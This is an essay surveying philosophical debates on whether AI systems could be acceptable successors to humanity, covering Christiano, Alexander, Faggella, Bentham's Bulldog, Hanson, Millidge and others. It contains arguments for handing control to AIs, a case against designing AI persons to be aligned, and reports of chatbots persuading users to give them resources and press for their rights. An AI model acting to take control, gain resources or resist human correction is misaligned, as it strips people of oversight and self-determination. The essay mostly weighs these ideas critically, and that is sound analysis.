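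Respect for boundaries matters even if one's own values are excellent. A utilitarian with a perfect plan for universal happiness might conclude, as a paperclip maximiser would, that the atoms in living people could be put to better use. Carlsmith thinks that killing or robbing those people would be wrong whatever the purpose. He adds that cooperative norms help agents with different values avoid conflict, so people may also have practical reasons to keep them.

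Carlsmith also recommends an attitude he calls "green", after a colour in the card game Magic: The Gathering. It includes respect for things one does not control, and pleasure in meeting them. He does not recommend trusting everything natural or strange. Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist, tried to live gently among grizzly bears, and one of them killed and ate him. Smallpox was natural, and people were right to eradicate it. Carlsmith concludes that people may deliberately influence the future, including the values of future agents, within ethical limits.

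These limits rule out cruel methods and total control, but they leave much undecided. People developed the norms of good neighbours for dealing with others who already existed and could object. Later generations own nothing yet, and nobody can ask them how much of the world their ancestors may keep or which descendants should come to exist.

### Attachment to what exists

In lectures at Oxford in 2015, and then in his book *Why Worry about Future Generations?* (2018), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that people care about later generations partly because they want what they already love and value to continue. In his view, impartial concern for everyone's welfare need not be the main reason.

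Scheffler distinguishes believing that something is valuable from valuing it oneself. Someone whose family has owned an antique rug for generations may see reasons to look after it that don't apply to an equally fine rug in a shop, and she will be upset if it burns. The piano teacher may agree that chess is a fine pursuit and feel nothing when a chess club closes, but she would grieve if her music school closed. People can only be attached in this way to what they already know, so the piano teacher cannot be attached to great-grandchildren she has never met, or to art they may invent, in the way she is to the people and music she knows. Scheffler doesn't consider this irrational, since nobody could be as attached to friends they have not yet made as to the friends they have.

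On this view, her wish that her descendants keep some of what she loves is part of why she cares about them, so it would be odd to tell her that she should care about them but not about whether they keep any of it. The view also gives her reasons to act. Scheffler points out that conservators have to work to preserve things, and that keeping something alive can take imagination and persistence. She could teach, endow a school, or campaign against a policy that would destroy the tradition.

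But Scheffler's conservatism does not support lock-in. He describes humans as a creative species that is always developing new ways to live and new things to value, so preserving humanity partly means preserving its unpredictability. If she could design great-grandchildren who were unable to lose interest in the piano, she would save the music but damage that unpredictability. He also says that other reasons can outweigh reasons of attachment. His argument therefore permits steering that hands things on and keeps them available, in the hope that later people will take them up. It gives her a stronger reason to intervene if her descendants would otherwise stop caring about anything or creating anything new.

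The philosopher Hilary Greaves, who reviewed the book, thought that some of Scheffler's reasons only describe what people care about, without showing that they should care about it. This matters when generations disagree, because the great-grandchildren will have attachments of their own, perhaps to a life without music, and could defend them with Scheffler's argument. Attachment can explain why each generation wants to keep what it has, but it can't be used to decide whose way of life should give way.

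## 2024 to 2026: the conditions a successor would have to meet

If attachment cannot settle whose way of life should give way, people can still ask what a newcomer would have to be like for them to give way gladly. In 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on getting AI to do what people want, asked which AIs with ends of their own would be "good successors", to whom people could reasonably hand over the world. This differs from asking whether an AI is aligned, which for Christiano means that it tries to do what its users want. People who put an aligned AI in charge of the world can still change their minds, so they give up very little.

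Christiano would count an AI as a good successor if he preferred giving it control to a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If a future with an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a future under a good successor must be worth more than 0.9. He guessed that unaligned AIs would on average achieve about 25% of the value an aligned one would, though he thought more reflection might move the figure to zero or above 90%. An average of 25% could mean that one unaligned AI in four is as good as an aligned one and the rest are worthless. It could also mean that each is worth a quarter as much, in which case none would pass his test.

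Christiano thought that people who expect to be happy with whatever AIs do are picturing them as children. He found it just as realistic to picture them as an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxies for profit, though he considered neither comparison accurate. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a later reply, objects that pessimists often have their own stereotype in mind, the paperclip maximiser.

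Christiano also separated the question of whether an AI's aims are good from whether people can wrong it. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a commentary on his post, compares such AIs to animals, which many people think deserve moral consideration because they can suffer, though nobody infers that animals should run the world. He feared that engineers would soon be able to build AIs that were very good at attracting sympathy, and that people would then hand over power out of kindness.

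### Trading places with strangers

Christiano's argument that some unaligned AIs would pass begins with the Golden Rule. He would be reluctant to let the people of Earth ruin the people of Alpha Centauri, even if the aliens could never repay the favour. An unaligned AI might be in a similar position, since humans have power over it only because they came first.

He then imagines a civilisation that simulates the evolution of life until intelligent beings appear, lets them develop almost to its own level, and gives them control of the real world. If every civilisation did this, each would lose its home and gain one in somebody else's world. Christiano calls this an interstellar shuffle and thinks it would be better for everyone than a 10% chance of extinction.

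Selfish civilisations could undermine the arrangement by accepting other civilisations' worlds and keeping their own. Suppose there are 100 civilisations, half of them generous and half selfish. If all of them gamble on building an aligned AI, 45 of each kind survive on average. If the generous ones instead hand their 50 worlds to whoever evolves in their simulations, half of those worlds go to selfish beings. Generous beings then hold 25 worlds and selfish ones hold 70, including the 45 that selfish civilisations kept. Christiano proposes testing the simulated beings and handing over only to those who would do the same for others. Generous beings would then hold 50 worlds and selfish ones 45. Even a civilisation that cares only about itself has some reason to cooperate, because it can't tell whether it is running the test or is itself being tested in a simulation.

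Christiano admits that this is a hopelessly impractical way to build an AI. Commenters also doubted that anyone could predict what aliens would do with real power, or notice if they were only pretending to be kind. The argument sets a condition on how a successor treats strangers, but not on what it enjoys or creates. It is most convincing for beings from roughly the same range of possible civilisations as us. A language model has no such history, so the argument gives little reason to trust one.

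Even if an unaligned AI would probably be a good successor, Christiano would prefer an aligned one, because people could then keep thinking before doing anything irreversible. He regards good successors as a fallback in case alignment proves too difficult.

### Alexander's conditions

Alexander wrote his own list with existing kinds of AI in mind. *Should The Future Be Human?* begins with two stories. In the first, AIs and humans live peacefully together until the AIs, and some people who have merged with machines, settle the galaxy. They remember humanity fondly, argue about politics, and make art that would baffle us as much as Joyce's *Ulysses* would baffle a caveman. Humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they prefer robot lovers to one another. In the second, a paperclip maximiser with no consciousness kills everyone and erases all record of human history. Alexander expects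 something in between, which he could consider basically fine or a catastrophe, depending on the details.

One of those details is consciousness. Alexander thinks its permanent disappearance would be a loss, perhaps a total one. If consciousness is a basic feature of information processing, anything clever enough to displace people will be at least as conscious as they are, but if only a few kinds of processing produce it, the successor may have none. Human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and Alexander notes that existing AIs have nothing like them. Requiring consciousness restricts what kind of thing the successor can be, but not what it values or how it takes over. The requirement is also hard to check, because an AI that has learned from human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any.

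Alexander would also be more willing to accept a successor made up of many distinct individuals. Millions of copies of a model already run at once, but together they might be more like a hive mind than a nation. He doesn't explain why this matters. It may be that friendship, rivalry and argument all need at least two parties. Someone who cared only about total happiness could do without this condition. Again, it restricts the successor's make-up rather than its values or its rise to power.

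Alexander's condition about art, science, philosophy and curiosity does restrict what a successor can value. Even a paperclip maximiser would study physics to build better machines, so scientific skill doesn't show that a successor is curious for curiosity's sake. If people make art mainly to impress one another, AIs with a different kind of individuality might have no use for it. Alexander thinks music is probably a by-product of how human brains work. Ruthless optimisation for a single goal might remove all these interests.

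Some people hope to avoid the problem by merging with AI. Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in 2017 that this was humanity's best chance of surviving superintelligence, according to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*. Alexander doubts that it will happen by default. He compares it to implanting guns in people's arms, which surgeons could already do but which would be a terrible idea. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a program could beat a program alone, but now the grandmaster adds nothing. Alexander expects any similar period for AI in general to end before anyone knows how to merge with it.

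### The alien fleet

The remaining condition is that the successor should not take over by force. Alexander uses it to answer Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015 called Musk a speciesist for preferring humans to future digital life forms. Speciesism, by analogy with racism, means favouring a species merely because it is one's own. Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human.

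Alexander imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet and learn that the aliens plan to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. A microbe or a computer virus might still defeat them, and Alexander bets that even Page would want to use one. He thinks it would be very strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people.

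The example works because the defenders don't have to believe humans are better than aliens. They can appeal to rights to life, liberty and property, which the aliens would also have if a human fleet attacked them. Someone can therefore think that digital minds matter as much as people and still resist any that attack. Alexander adds that aliens who want to kill humanity are not as superior as they think. So the ban on force rules out some values as well as restricting the process of succession, because a successor that will kill for resources evidently doesn't care much about its victims.

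But Page objected to Musk's preference for humans in general, and the example covers only successors that attack. If humans and AIs both wanted to settle an empty planet, someone who always sided with the humans could not claim self-defence. That person would have to point to a relevant difference between the two or defend partiality itself. Like Hanson's shared law, a ban on force does not determine what a peaceful winner will care about, so Alexander needs his other conditions as well. He does not expect AIs to meet these conditions unless people work to make that happen.

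### A worthy successor

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, is a prominent advocate of successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place. He uses the phrase "worthy successor" for an AI so capable and wise that people would gladly let it determine the future of life in their place. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium he organised in New York in September 2025, attended by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Faggella told them that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch, and suggested that people should let AI carry the flame if it could carry it much further and feel kinds of bliss that people cannot imagine.

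Under this argument, a successor must have valuable experiences and must spread them further than humans could. Hanson, who wants a successor to be adaptive, would recognise the second condition. The two conditions restrict what the successor is and what it achieves, but not how it comes to power, so Alexander's alien fleet could meet them if the aliens were happier than humans and better at settling planets.

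Guests at the symposium disagreed about what should happen to people. A biologist hoped that they would merge with AI, though he expected only a select group to do so. A researcher from a major AI company did not mind if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. Carlsmith offered a milder interpretation on The Trajectory, a podcast with a series on worthy successors. He described the successor as a civilisation that grows wiser, and AIs as tools that help people think more clearly.

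Vox argues against Faggella that value is always value to someone, and that people are valuable to themselves. This is a good objection to ranking species from a cosmic point of view. But a conscious AI's life could be valuable to the AI in the same way, so the objection does not show that AIs matter less. It does give existing people a claim, which the existence of happier beings elsewhere does not automatically cancel.

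### Handing over to AIs that reflect

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) pays much more attention to how a handover would happen. The author, a utilitarian blogger, wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought. It argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, but only after meeting six conditions.

| Condition | What the AIs must show | What it restricts |
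|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that they are not secretly scheming, from friendly behaviour when they could misbehave or from study of their inner workings | Values |
| Philosophical aptitude | A real interest in moral truth, some moral views that people do not share, and willingness to change their minds | Values, and how the AIs revise them |
| No lock-in | No wish to fix their current values without strong reason to think them correct | How the AIs revise their values |
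| Coherence | Fairly stable preferences that change only for good reasons | How the AIs revise their values |
| Intelligence | Enough ability for each decision they receive, and immense superiority before they receive most of them | Ability, and so the timing of the handover |
| Testing | Good decisions when little is at stake, such as in running a company, then a period of advising humans on important matters | The process of handover |

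None of these conditions specifies what the AIs must end up valuing. The AIs could still qualify if they reasoned their way to the same opinion of music as the piano teacher's great-grandchildren. Under Alexander's list, the loss of music would count against them, however good their reasoning was.

The essay's case for handing over is that AIs could become more virtuous than people, far more intelligent, and fast enough to cope with very rapid change. The essay also argues that small moral errors could waste most of the future. For example, some philosophers think the value of a population is its total welfare. Others think an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above some critical level. Suppose a civilisation creates a million lives with a welfare of 1 each. On the total view, this adds a million units of value. If the critical level is 2, each life counts as 1 − 2 = −1,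 so the civilisation has reduced value by a million units.

If there are moral facts, Bentham's Bulldog expects reflective AIs to find them and create something close to the best possible world. If there are none, the AIs should work out a compromise among the theories people would hold after ideal reflection. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that such a compromise would be worth less than a tenth as much as the best world, and that the unguided world we can expect if humans stay in charge would be worth less than a tenth as much as the compromise.

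These guesses make a handover look attractive even at long odds. Let the best world be worth 1, the unguided world 0.01 and a failed handover 0. A handover that leads either to the best world or to failure is then worth trying if its chance of success is above 1%. But a bad successor could fill the universe with suffering. If failure is worth −1, a handover with probability p of success beats the unguided world only if

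p − (1 − p) > 0.01

which means that p must be above 50.5%. The essay's conditions are there to raise p, and people can also wait while the evidence improves, since they can still hand over later.

Much therefore depends on whether anyone could tell that an AI was good at ethics. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans, and compares a human veto over wise AIs to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. But Carlsen shows his skill by winning games under rules the beginner accepts, and no similar result would settle who was right when an AI and its human examiners disagreed about ethics. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that people cannot verify answers in ethics as they can in many other fields.

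Another worry is that people might not want what the AIs recommend. An environmentalist, for example, may care about forests but not about promoting whatever turns out to be good. Bentham's Bulldog replies that if you would want something after more thought, you have a reason to want it now, just as you have a reason not to drink poison that you think is water. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that values will drift far from today's anyway unless somebody locks them in, so people may as well have wise guides. But the poison example involves a mistake of fact, and the environmentalist may know all the facts. The argument about drift is stronger, but it shows only that reflective AIs might be better than leaving the change in values to chance.

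The essay also proposes some protections for people. They could keep the solar system and a good share of other resources, while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. If the handover came early, a legal process might allow people to take power back. The AIs would have to honour these arrangements after they had become strong enough to ignore them, so the protections depend on the first condition, alignment.

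Schwitzgebel (2025) criticizes that condition in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*. He argues that if AIs have the moral standing of a human, for instance because they can feel joy and suffering, nobody should design them to be reliably harmless to humans or to share human goals. His reason is that a person with proper self-respect will sometimes act against others to protect their own interests. If he is right, the more a successor resembles the conscious individuals Alexander hopes for, the less right people have to demand that it put them first. They could still demand that it not deceive them, which is most of what alignment means in the essay.

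### Loyalty to one's own kind

Nina Panickssery rejects the idea that people should choose to make way for something better. In *Why I am not a successionist* she grants that a definition of value that required human bodies would be hard to justify. She objects because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she thinks successionists deny that this preference counts at all.

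Even so, she would accept very gradual improvement if each generation came from the last and endorsed the next. She contrasts the evolution of humans from chimps with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps, and take over the planet. She might even accept a faithful simulation in which her family and their descendants lived and evolved very fast, provided that every generation had a full life. Her conditions therefore restrict the process but barely restrict the values that result. If human extinction were almost inevitable, she would think it worth trying to build a worthy successor.

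One commenter replied that he has an inborn desire to hurt people who oppose him and works hard to suppress it. He argued that people therefore need a further reason before acting on an instinct. He also thought humans could come to love artificial beings as they love grandchildren. His example shows that biology alone does not justify Panickssery's preference. But most people still endorse loyalty to their family after reflecting on it, which is often not true of a desire to hurt opponents. Her preference gives her good grounds for refusing to give up her own family's place, but weaker grounds for forbidding other people to create different minds far away.

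Another commenter proposed dividing the universe. People with ordinary values would get everything within a billion light years, and those who wanted to maximise value impartially would get the rest. If people can reach about ten billion light years, as a third commenter estimated, the first group would get (1/10)³, or a thousandth, of the volume, which still contains an enormous number of galaxies. But some values concern what happens everywhere. As a further commenter pointed out, filling one part of the universe with vegans does not make up for filling another part with factory farms. The essay on reflective AIs proposes a similar division and faces the same difficulty.

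A critic writing in 2026 distinguishes two claims that successionists make. One is that humans should not steer the future. The other is that a universe with only AIs, and no humans or animals, could be at least as good as ours. People can accept the first claim without the second. For example, some would let AIs govern a thriving human population.

The same critic imagines someone offering to replace a forest with plastic plants. When you object that real plants grow, smell nice and shelter insects, he promises plastic ones that do more of each. The critic argues that nobody can list everything good about a forest, so a replacement built from the list will lose whatever the list left out. One commenter answered that plastic makes the example too easy. He described a forest of giant redwoods with peaches, walnuts, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes, and said he would be delighted if it existed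 but would not want it to replace every other forest.

Both have a point, since a replacement can be better than the original, but a list of good features is a poor guarantee that it will be. Alexander's and Faggella's conditions are also lists, and a successor could be conscious, curious and peaceful and still lack something that nobody thought to write down. Just as the commenter can visit his new forest and compare it with an old one, people could live alongside AIs for a long time before deciding whether to trust them with everything.

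### Why the idea spreads

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit asks why successionism might spread, whether or not it is true. He starts from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but want to think of themselves as good. Successionism relieves this tension by letting them see themselves as heroes on the right side of history. It can also draw on ideas that are already popular, such as the cruelty of humans, the fight against prejudice, the inevitability of progress, and Moravec's picture of machines as humanity's children.

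Explaining why people hold a belief does not refute it. If AI developers would find successionism comforting whether it was true or false, the fact that many of them believe it is poor evidence for it, but this does not affect the strength of their arguments. One commenter complained that Kulveit had analysed his opponents' psychology before answering them, and said much the same post could be written about people who fear AI. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about the spread of pessimism.

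Kulveit believes successionism is false and dangerous, and he gives his reasons in an appendix. He points out that some successionists defend the modest claim that a handover might one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that whatever handover is now on the way will be good. Alexander and Christiano would agree that the second claim does not follow from the first. Kulveit also thinks people could become much wiser, individually and together, before they decide. He warns that an AI may get better at persuasion without getting better at moral philosophy, since some chatbots have already talked users into giving them resources and campaigning for their rights. This is a serious problem for any test in which an AI has to impress a panel of philosophers.

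He also argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists would mainly have to rely on force or trickery. Alexander's first story suggests another route, in which people freely choose the company of machines until hardly anyone has children. Nobody forces or tricks them, but each person's choice affects a future that others wanted for their own descendants.

### The argument among the companies

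In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies began to argue publicly about control, the first of the two claims. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman said that a cure for cancer was a terrible sales pitch if it meant losing all control over the future. Axios then reported that people at Anthropic commonly believe humanity should give up some decisions to superintelligent systems. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reported that many took the rival executives' remarks as criticism of Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

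Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that even if they were right, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for such decisions. He thinks the same argument applies to government by AI. This conflicts with a view that Bentham's Bulldog finds plausible, that democratic participation matters only because of the decisions it produces. Amodei is often happy to leave tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug to AI, but he distinguished these from governing a society.

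The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* cites two earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief. In late 2024 he forecast that AIs would become leaders and give humans orders. In February 2026 he told The New York Times that people would want AI to take charge of cases where lives or safety were at stake. The first remark is a forecast, and the second may concern only particular tasks, so neither shows that he favours government by AI.

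In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei has consistently called for democratic control, but doubts that any AI company has a workable plan to maintain that control. He argues that if people build superintelligent AI, the alternatives to letting AIs take charge are either worse or too unstable to last. If he is right, a company's leaders could sincerely oppose a handover and still bring one about.

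*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* makes the related complaint that nobody has voted on whether to build such machines at all, which a legitimate democratic process would decide first. Amodei has said that some form of joint oversight by elected governments may be the right direction. Alexander's ban on force would not require such a vote, because a company can create humanity's successor without attacking anyone.

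## 2024 to 2026: whether competition tends to produce values worth having

People would have little need for lists of conditions if they could trust competition to produce decent successors. Hanson had trusted it more than most, but from 2024 he argued that it was no longer working in his own society.

In "Beware Cultural Drift", an essay for Quillette, Robin Hanson argues that people owe their success mainly to culture, because they copy whoever seems to be doing well and useful habits accumulate. Many habits can vary within a society, so the better ones can spread, as when one firm buys a better machine and others eventually adopt it. But some norms work only if nearly everybody shares them, such as those about what earns respect, when to marry and how many children to have. Selection can improve these shared norms only by acting on whole societies, when those with worse norms shrink, break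 up or start copying their neighbours.

This requires many separate societies, real penalties for failure, and norms that change slowly enough for their results to show. Hanson thinks the last few centuries have damaged all three conditions. Thousands of peasant cultures have merged into nations, and the elites of those nations have merged into something like a single world culture. Wealth and peace shield societies from the consequences of their mistakes. New technology keeps changing the conditions that norms have to suit, while people admire campaigners who change the norms. He calls the result cultural drift.

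The effect of competition on norms depends heavily on the number of societies. Suppose every society's norms change at random each century, usually for the worse. On some scale of how well norms work, the changes follow a bell curve with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. At the end of the century, everyone copies the society that did best. With a thousand societies, the best change averages about +2.2, so norms improve quickly. With three, it averages about −0.15, so norms slowly get worse. A single world society has no other society to copy, so its norms lose an average of one point per century.

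Hanson's main evidence is the birth rate. In most rich countries and many poorer ones, women have fewer than the about 2.1 children each needed to keep the population steady. South Korean women had about 0.7 in 2023. He expects shrinking populations to slow innovation, and he expects small religious groups with large families, such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, to eventually replace the present world culture. In surveys, countries' stated values have moved apart since 1981, which is evidence against a single world culture. But countries can disagree about divorce and obedience and still share the norms that keep families small.

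Cultural drift is not quite the same as value drift. If the piano teacher's granddaughters decided not to have children, for reasons she would have accepted, their values would not have drifted in the usual sense, but Hanson would still worry.

### From tolerance to repair

In 2023 Hanson asked people to accept that their descendants would value strange things, but he later objected to what his own contemporaries value. The two positions are consistent if he was only ever willing to accept change that selection kept in check. But he can no longer complain that other people hold descendants to a standard, because he also requires that their way of life be able to last.

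Restoring selection would also require some deliberate control, because societies would have to separate again and somebody would have to let a few of them fail. Hanson had doubted that anyone could or should control change on such a scale.

This is partly why he came to hope that AI might help. Artificial minds could keep the economy growing while the human population fell. They might also form many rival groups that multiplied and failed quickly, so that selection could correct the norms each group shared. Whether selection could do this depends on how varied the minds are, because millions of copies of a few models, all trained on much the same text, would be another monoculture.

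One objection is that "adaptive" does not mean "good". If a society married girls off at fifteen and kept them out of school, its birth rate might rise, but few of Hanson's readers would call that progress. He can answer that even a good value is lost when no one is left to hold it, so people who love music need children or pupils to pass that love on to. This makes survival necessary for a good way of life, but not sufficient.

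The diagnosis may also be wrong, because harmful ideas can spread through selection rather than drift. Suppose that couples who hold an idea have 1.5 children on average and other couples have 3, but that six in ten of the other couples' children pick up the idea from school and friends. A hundred adults without the idea have 150 children, of whom only 60 remain without it. A hundred adults with the idea have 75 children who keep it, and the 90 converts add to that number. The idea's share of the population therefore grows every generation, and once nearly everyone holds it, the population falls by a quarter each generation. The idea outcompetes the alternative because it gains more people through conversion than it loses through lower fertility, even though it shrinks the population that holds it.

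Hanson could reply that this is his point, since strong selection among whole societies would eliminate any society that caught such an idea. But more rivalry among ideas would make this one spread faster. Distance between societies would help, because some of them would then never catch it.

### Engines and hearts

Hanson's charge that Yudkowsky and Soares would have to reject all changed descendants comes from his review of their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He compares their claim about AI training with evolution, where nobody who studied our ancestors could easily have foreseen that people would want ice cream, artificial sweeteners or sex with contraception. The book argues that killing us would be useful for most of the things powerful AIs might want. It also argues that minds capable of joy are rare among possible minds, so training is unlikely to produce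 one.

Hanson argues that the book's reasoning is not specific to machines. It applies equally to any division of the future creatures changed by selection or training into a small "us" and a big "them". We cannot predict what they will want, and they will be far stronger, so the book's reasoning implies that they will kill us and that we must prevent them from existing. Hanson adds that if joy is so rare, neither group will have any, so it is hard to see why anyone should mind.

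Some people had told him that AIs differ from other descendants because they will change faster. He answers that human culture changes fast too, and that he is not sure why calendar years should matter more than how much the creatures involved live through. But calendar years matter a good deal to people alive now, because an AI built in the next few years could kill them and distant descendants cannot. The argument about losing what we value applies to human descendants much more easily than the argument about being killed does.

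Hanson also doubts that joy is rare, that training reveals nothing about later wants, and that all influence over AIs must come early. Instead of relying on early influence, people might spend a long time observing what AIs do and rewarding the behaviour they like. The second claim he doubts is stronger than those in most of the passages he quotes, which describe the link between training and wants as complicated and unpredictable, not as absent. But he can fairly reply that if engineers could predict even the broad features of an AI's values, they could aim for broad features that people like.

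A coauthor of the book, apparently Yudkowsky, replied beneath the review. He wrote that fun and other good things can last because beings who love fun want to make more beings who love it. Most ways of banging iron together don't produce a working engine, he argued, but that doesn't mean every change to a car's design will stop the car. An engineer who understands engines can improve one, though random changes to the blueprint will ruin it. Hanson asked whether people could make such knowledgeable changes more easily in human descendants than in AIs.

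The reply distinguishes guided from unguided change, and so implicitly concedes that human descendants would also be in danger if their development were left to chance. This removes the double standard Hanson complains of but raises a much larger worry. Hanson suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares give that worry little weight because they regard culture as minor compared with DNA. If they are right about DNA, human children inherit most of a working mechanism for forming values, and their parents make only small adjustments to it.

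The engine is a misleading comparison in one respect, since nobody makes engines by selection. Selection produced the heart without a designer, and it has kept hearts pumping for about half a billion years because animals whose hearts fail early leave no young. Working hearts must be as rare among possible lumps of muscle as engines are among possible lumps of iron, but nearly every animal that needs a heart has a working one. So the rarity of joy among possible minds does not settle how common it will be among the minds that actually arise.

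The two men are closer on random change than their quarrel suggests. Hanson complains that modern culture keeps changing while nothing removes the bad versions. They disagree about whether selection can remove them. Selection preserves hearts because hearts serve a function, and it will preserve joy or friendship only as long as they serve one too.

### Competition that keeps variety

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that many of the things people value are useful in competition. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Millidge 2026), the text of a talk from December 2025, contrasts "AI monotheism", in which one AI takes over everything, with "AI polytheism", in which perhaps trillions of AIs compete. Alexander's essay on Moloch makes the second future look bleak, because AIs that copied themselves freely would soon have to spend everything they had on competing.

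Millidge points out that plankton already live like this. They drift in much the same water, live on the same sunlight and multiply to the limit, yet no single species has replaced the rest. He gives several reasons. Improving one ability brings diminishing returns and uses energy that others need, so creatures specialise. Each new species also creates opportunities for others to live off it or beside it. And when a species becomes very successful, rivals that evolve ways to exploit or resist it do well. Biologists call this last effect frequency-dependent selection, meaning that how well a type does depends on how common it is.

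A small model shows how it works. Let p be type A's share of the population. In each period type A's numbers grow by the factor

1.2 − 0.4p

and type B's by the factor 1.0, so that B stays level. When A is rare, its numbers grow by almost 20% a period. When it makes up 90% of the population, the factor is 0.84 and its numbers shrink. The shares stop changing when the two factors are equal:

1.2 − 0.4p = 1.0, so p = 0.5

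A's share of the population moves towards a half whether it starts at 1% or 99%. From 1%, it passes a third after 28 periods and then rises slowly. But in the constant-advantage model of growers and enjoyers, the faster type's share never stops rising.

The outcome depends on how much crowding hurts type A. If A's growth factor were 1.2 − 0.25p, A would settle at 80% of the population. If it were 1.2 − 0.1p, A would still grow by 10% a period when it had nearly the whole population, and B's share would shrink toward zero. Anyone who hopes that enjoyers will survive this way therefore needs a reason to think that growers do badly enough when they are common.

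The model also does not require either half to contain anything worth having. A and B could be music lovers and chess players, but they could also be a paperclip maker and a staple maker, with nobody conscious in either factory. Millidge accepts that plankton presumably have no values. Their diversity is evidence against the claim that competition makes everything identical, but that is only part of what Alexander and Bostrom fear.

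### Where kindness came from

Millidge also argues from human history that competition cannot be as harmful to values as pessimists claim, because people evolved under harsh competition and still developed love, curiosity and a sense of justice. A group that cooperates can beat many individuals acting alone. Affection gives an animal allies who help it when it is in trouble, and play and curiosity make it explore. Anger and envy lead it to punish cheats and resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Pets and other mammals show versions of all these. Human societies built on these drives with ideas like duty, honour and, much later, liberalism, which lets people who disagree about a lot work together. Millidge thinks a society of AIs might develop similar arrangements for similar reasons.

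Alexander counted spare resources among the things that protect what people value. Millidge thinks that creatures with resources to spare mostly drift, and that most ways of drifting are bad. Hanson makes a similar complaint about rich modern societies. But people also use spare resources on purpose, as when a piano teacher chooses to spend free evenings playing Schubert.

Competition produced us, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that competition tends to produce values worth having. Only creatures whose own history led to recognisable values could ask whether competition leads to them, just as Bostrom's observers can live only on planets where life succeeded. Competition also produced wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive. One reader of the talk thought evolution could have produced quite different drives that also led a clever, social, tool-using animal to breed. Such an animal's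 social instincts might differ from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's.

Millidge thinks cooperative values arise only under certain conditions. The agents must have roughly equal power, be able to gain from dealing with one another, communicate well, and remember who cheated. Cheating must be possible, because honesty and loyalty are largely defences against it. The agents must also be unable to work out every consequence of their actions. They follow rules such as "Thou shalt not steal" because they cannot calculate each time whether a theft will backfire.

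AIs might fail to meet these conditions even if their world were peaceful. If they could read one another's minds, cheating might vanish, and the values that guard against it would lose their use. If they could calculate well enough, they would need no rules about stealing and could keep computing the best moment to betray a partner. Millidge allows that they might always find that it is best never to do so. He says such a world would have something like civilisation, but not values as moral philosophers understand them.

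The competitors might also merge. Disloyalty has limited the size of empires, since a pharaoh who sent a general to take more land risked the general making himself pharaoh. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in close contact with it. Millidge compares the result to single cells joining to form animals, and he admits that it might end in a singleton. He hopes that its values would at least be a blend, since a mind that didn't care about paperclips would not merge with one that cared only about paperclips. But a reader pointed out that a mind that wants staples and has 1% of the bargaining power might gladly merge on terms that give staples a 1% weight. The blend would be worthless if all the aims in it were, and people with little power would get little weight in it.

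### Strategists and friends

The most probing reply appears in the discussion below the *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*. It is probably by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn. The commenter draws two distinctions that Millidge had treated as one. The first is between caring about a friend for her own sake and treating her well because it benefits you. The second is between working out each time that kindness benefits you and acting on a habit formed when it did.

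Habits of that sort break easily. As a child, the commenter learned to ask his parents to drive him places, and he stopped when the habit was no longer useful. He used one kind of appointment calendar for five years, then switched to another when someone gave him a good reason. People revise such habits all the time without being superintelligent. So an AI that is kind out of habit will betray its allies a little later than one that calculates, once it notices that betrayal has become advantageous. The commenter considers neither AI a friend, and he wants the distant future to contain friendship.

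Numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose that two agents meet repeatedly. Each gets 3 from a meeting if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, that one gets 5 and the other gets nothing. After each meeting there is a chance d that they will meet again, and anyone whose partner betrays them never cooperates with that partner again. Cooperating throughout is then worth 3/(1 − d), and betraying straight away is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). A strategist who cares only about its own total will cooperate if

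3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d), or d ≥ 0.5

With a 90% chance of meeting again, cooperation is worth 30 to the strategist and betrayal 14. With a 40% chance, cooperation is worth 5 and betrayal about 5.7, so it betrays its partner. Suppose instead that a friend gives her partner's payoff 70% of the weight she gives her own. Even if she is certain that they will never meet again, cooperation is worth 3 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1 to her and betrayal 5, so she has no reason to change her behaviour when the chance of another meeting falls.

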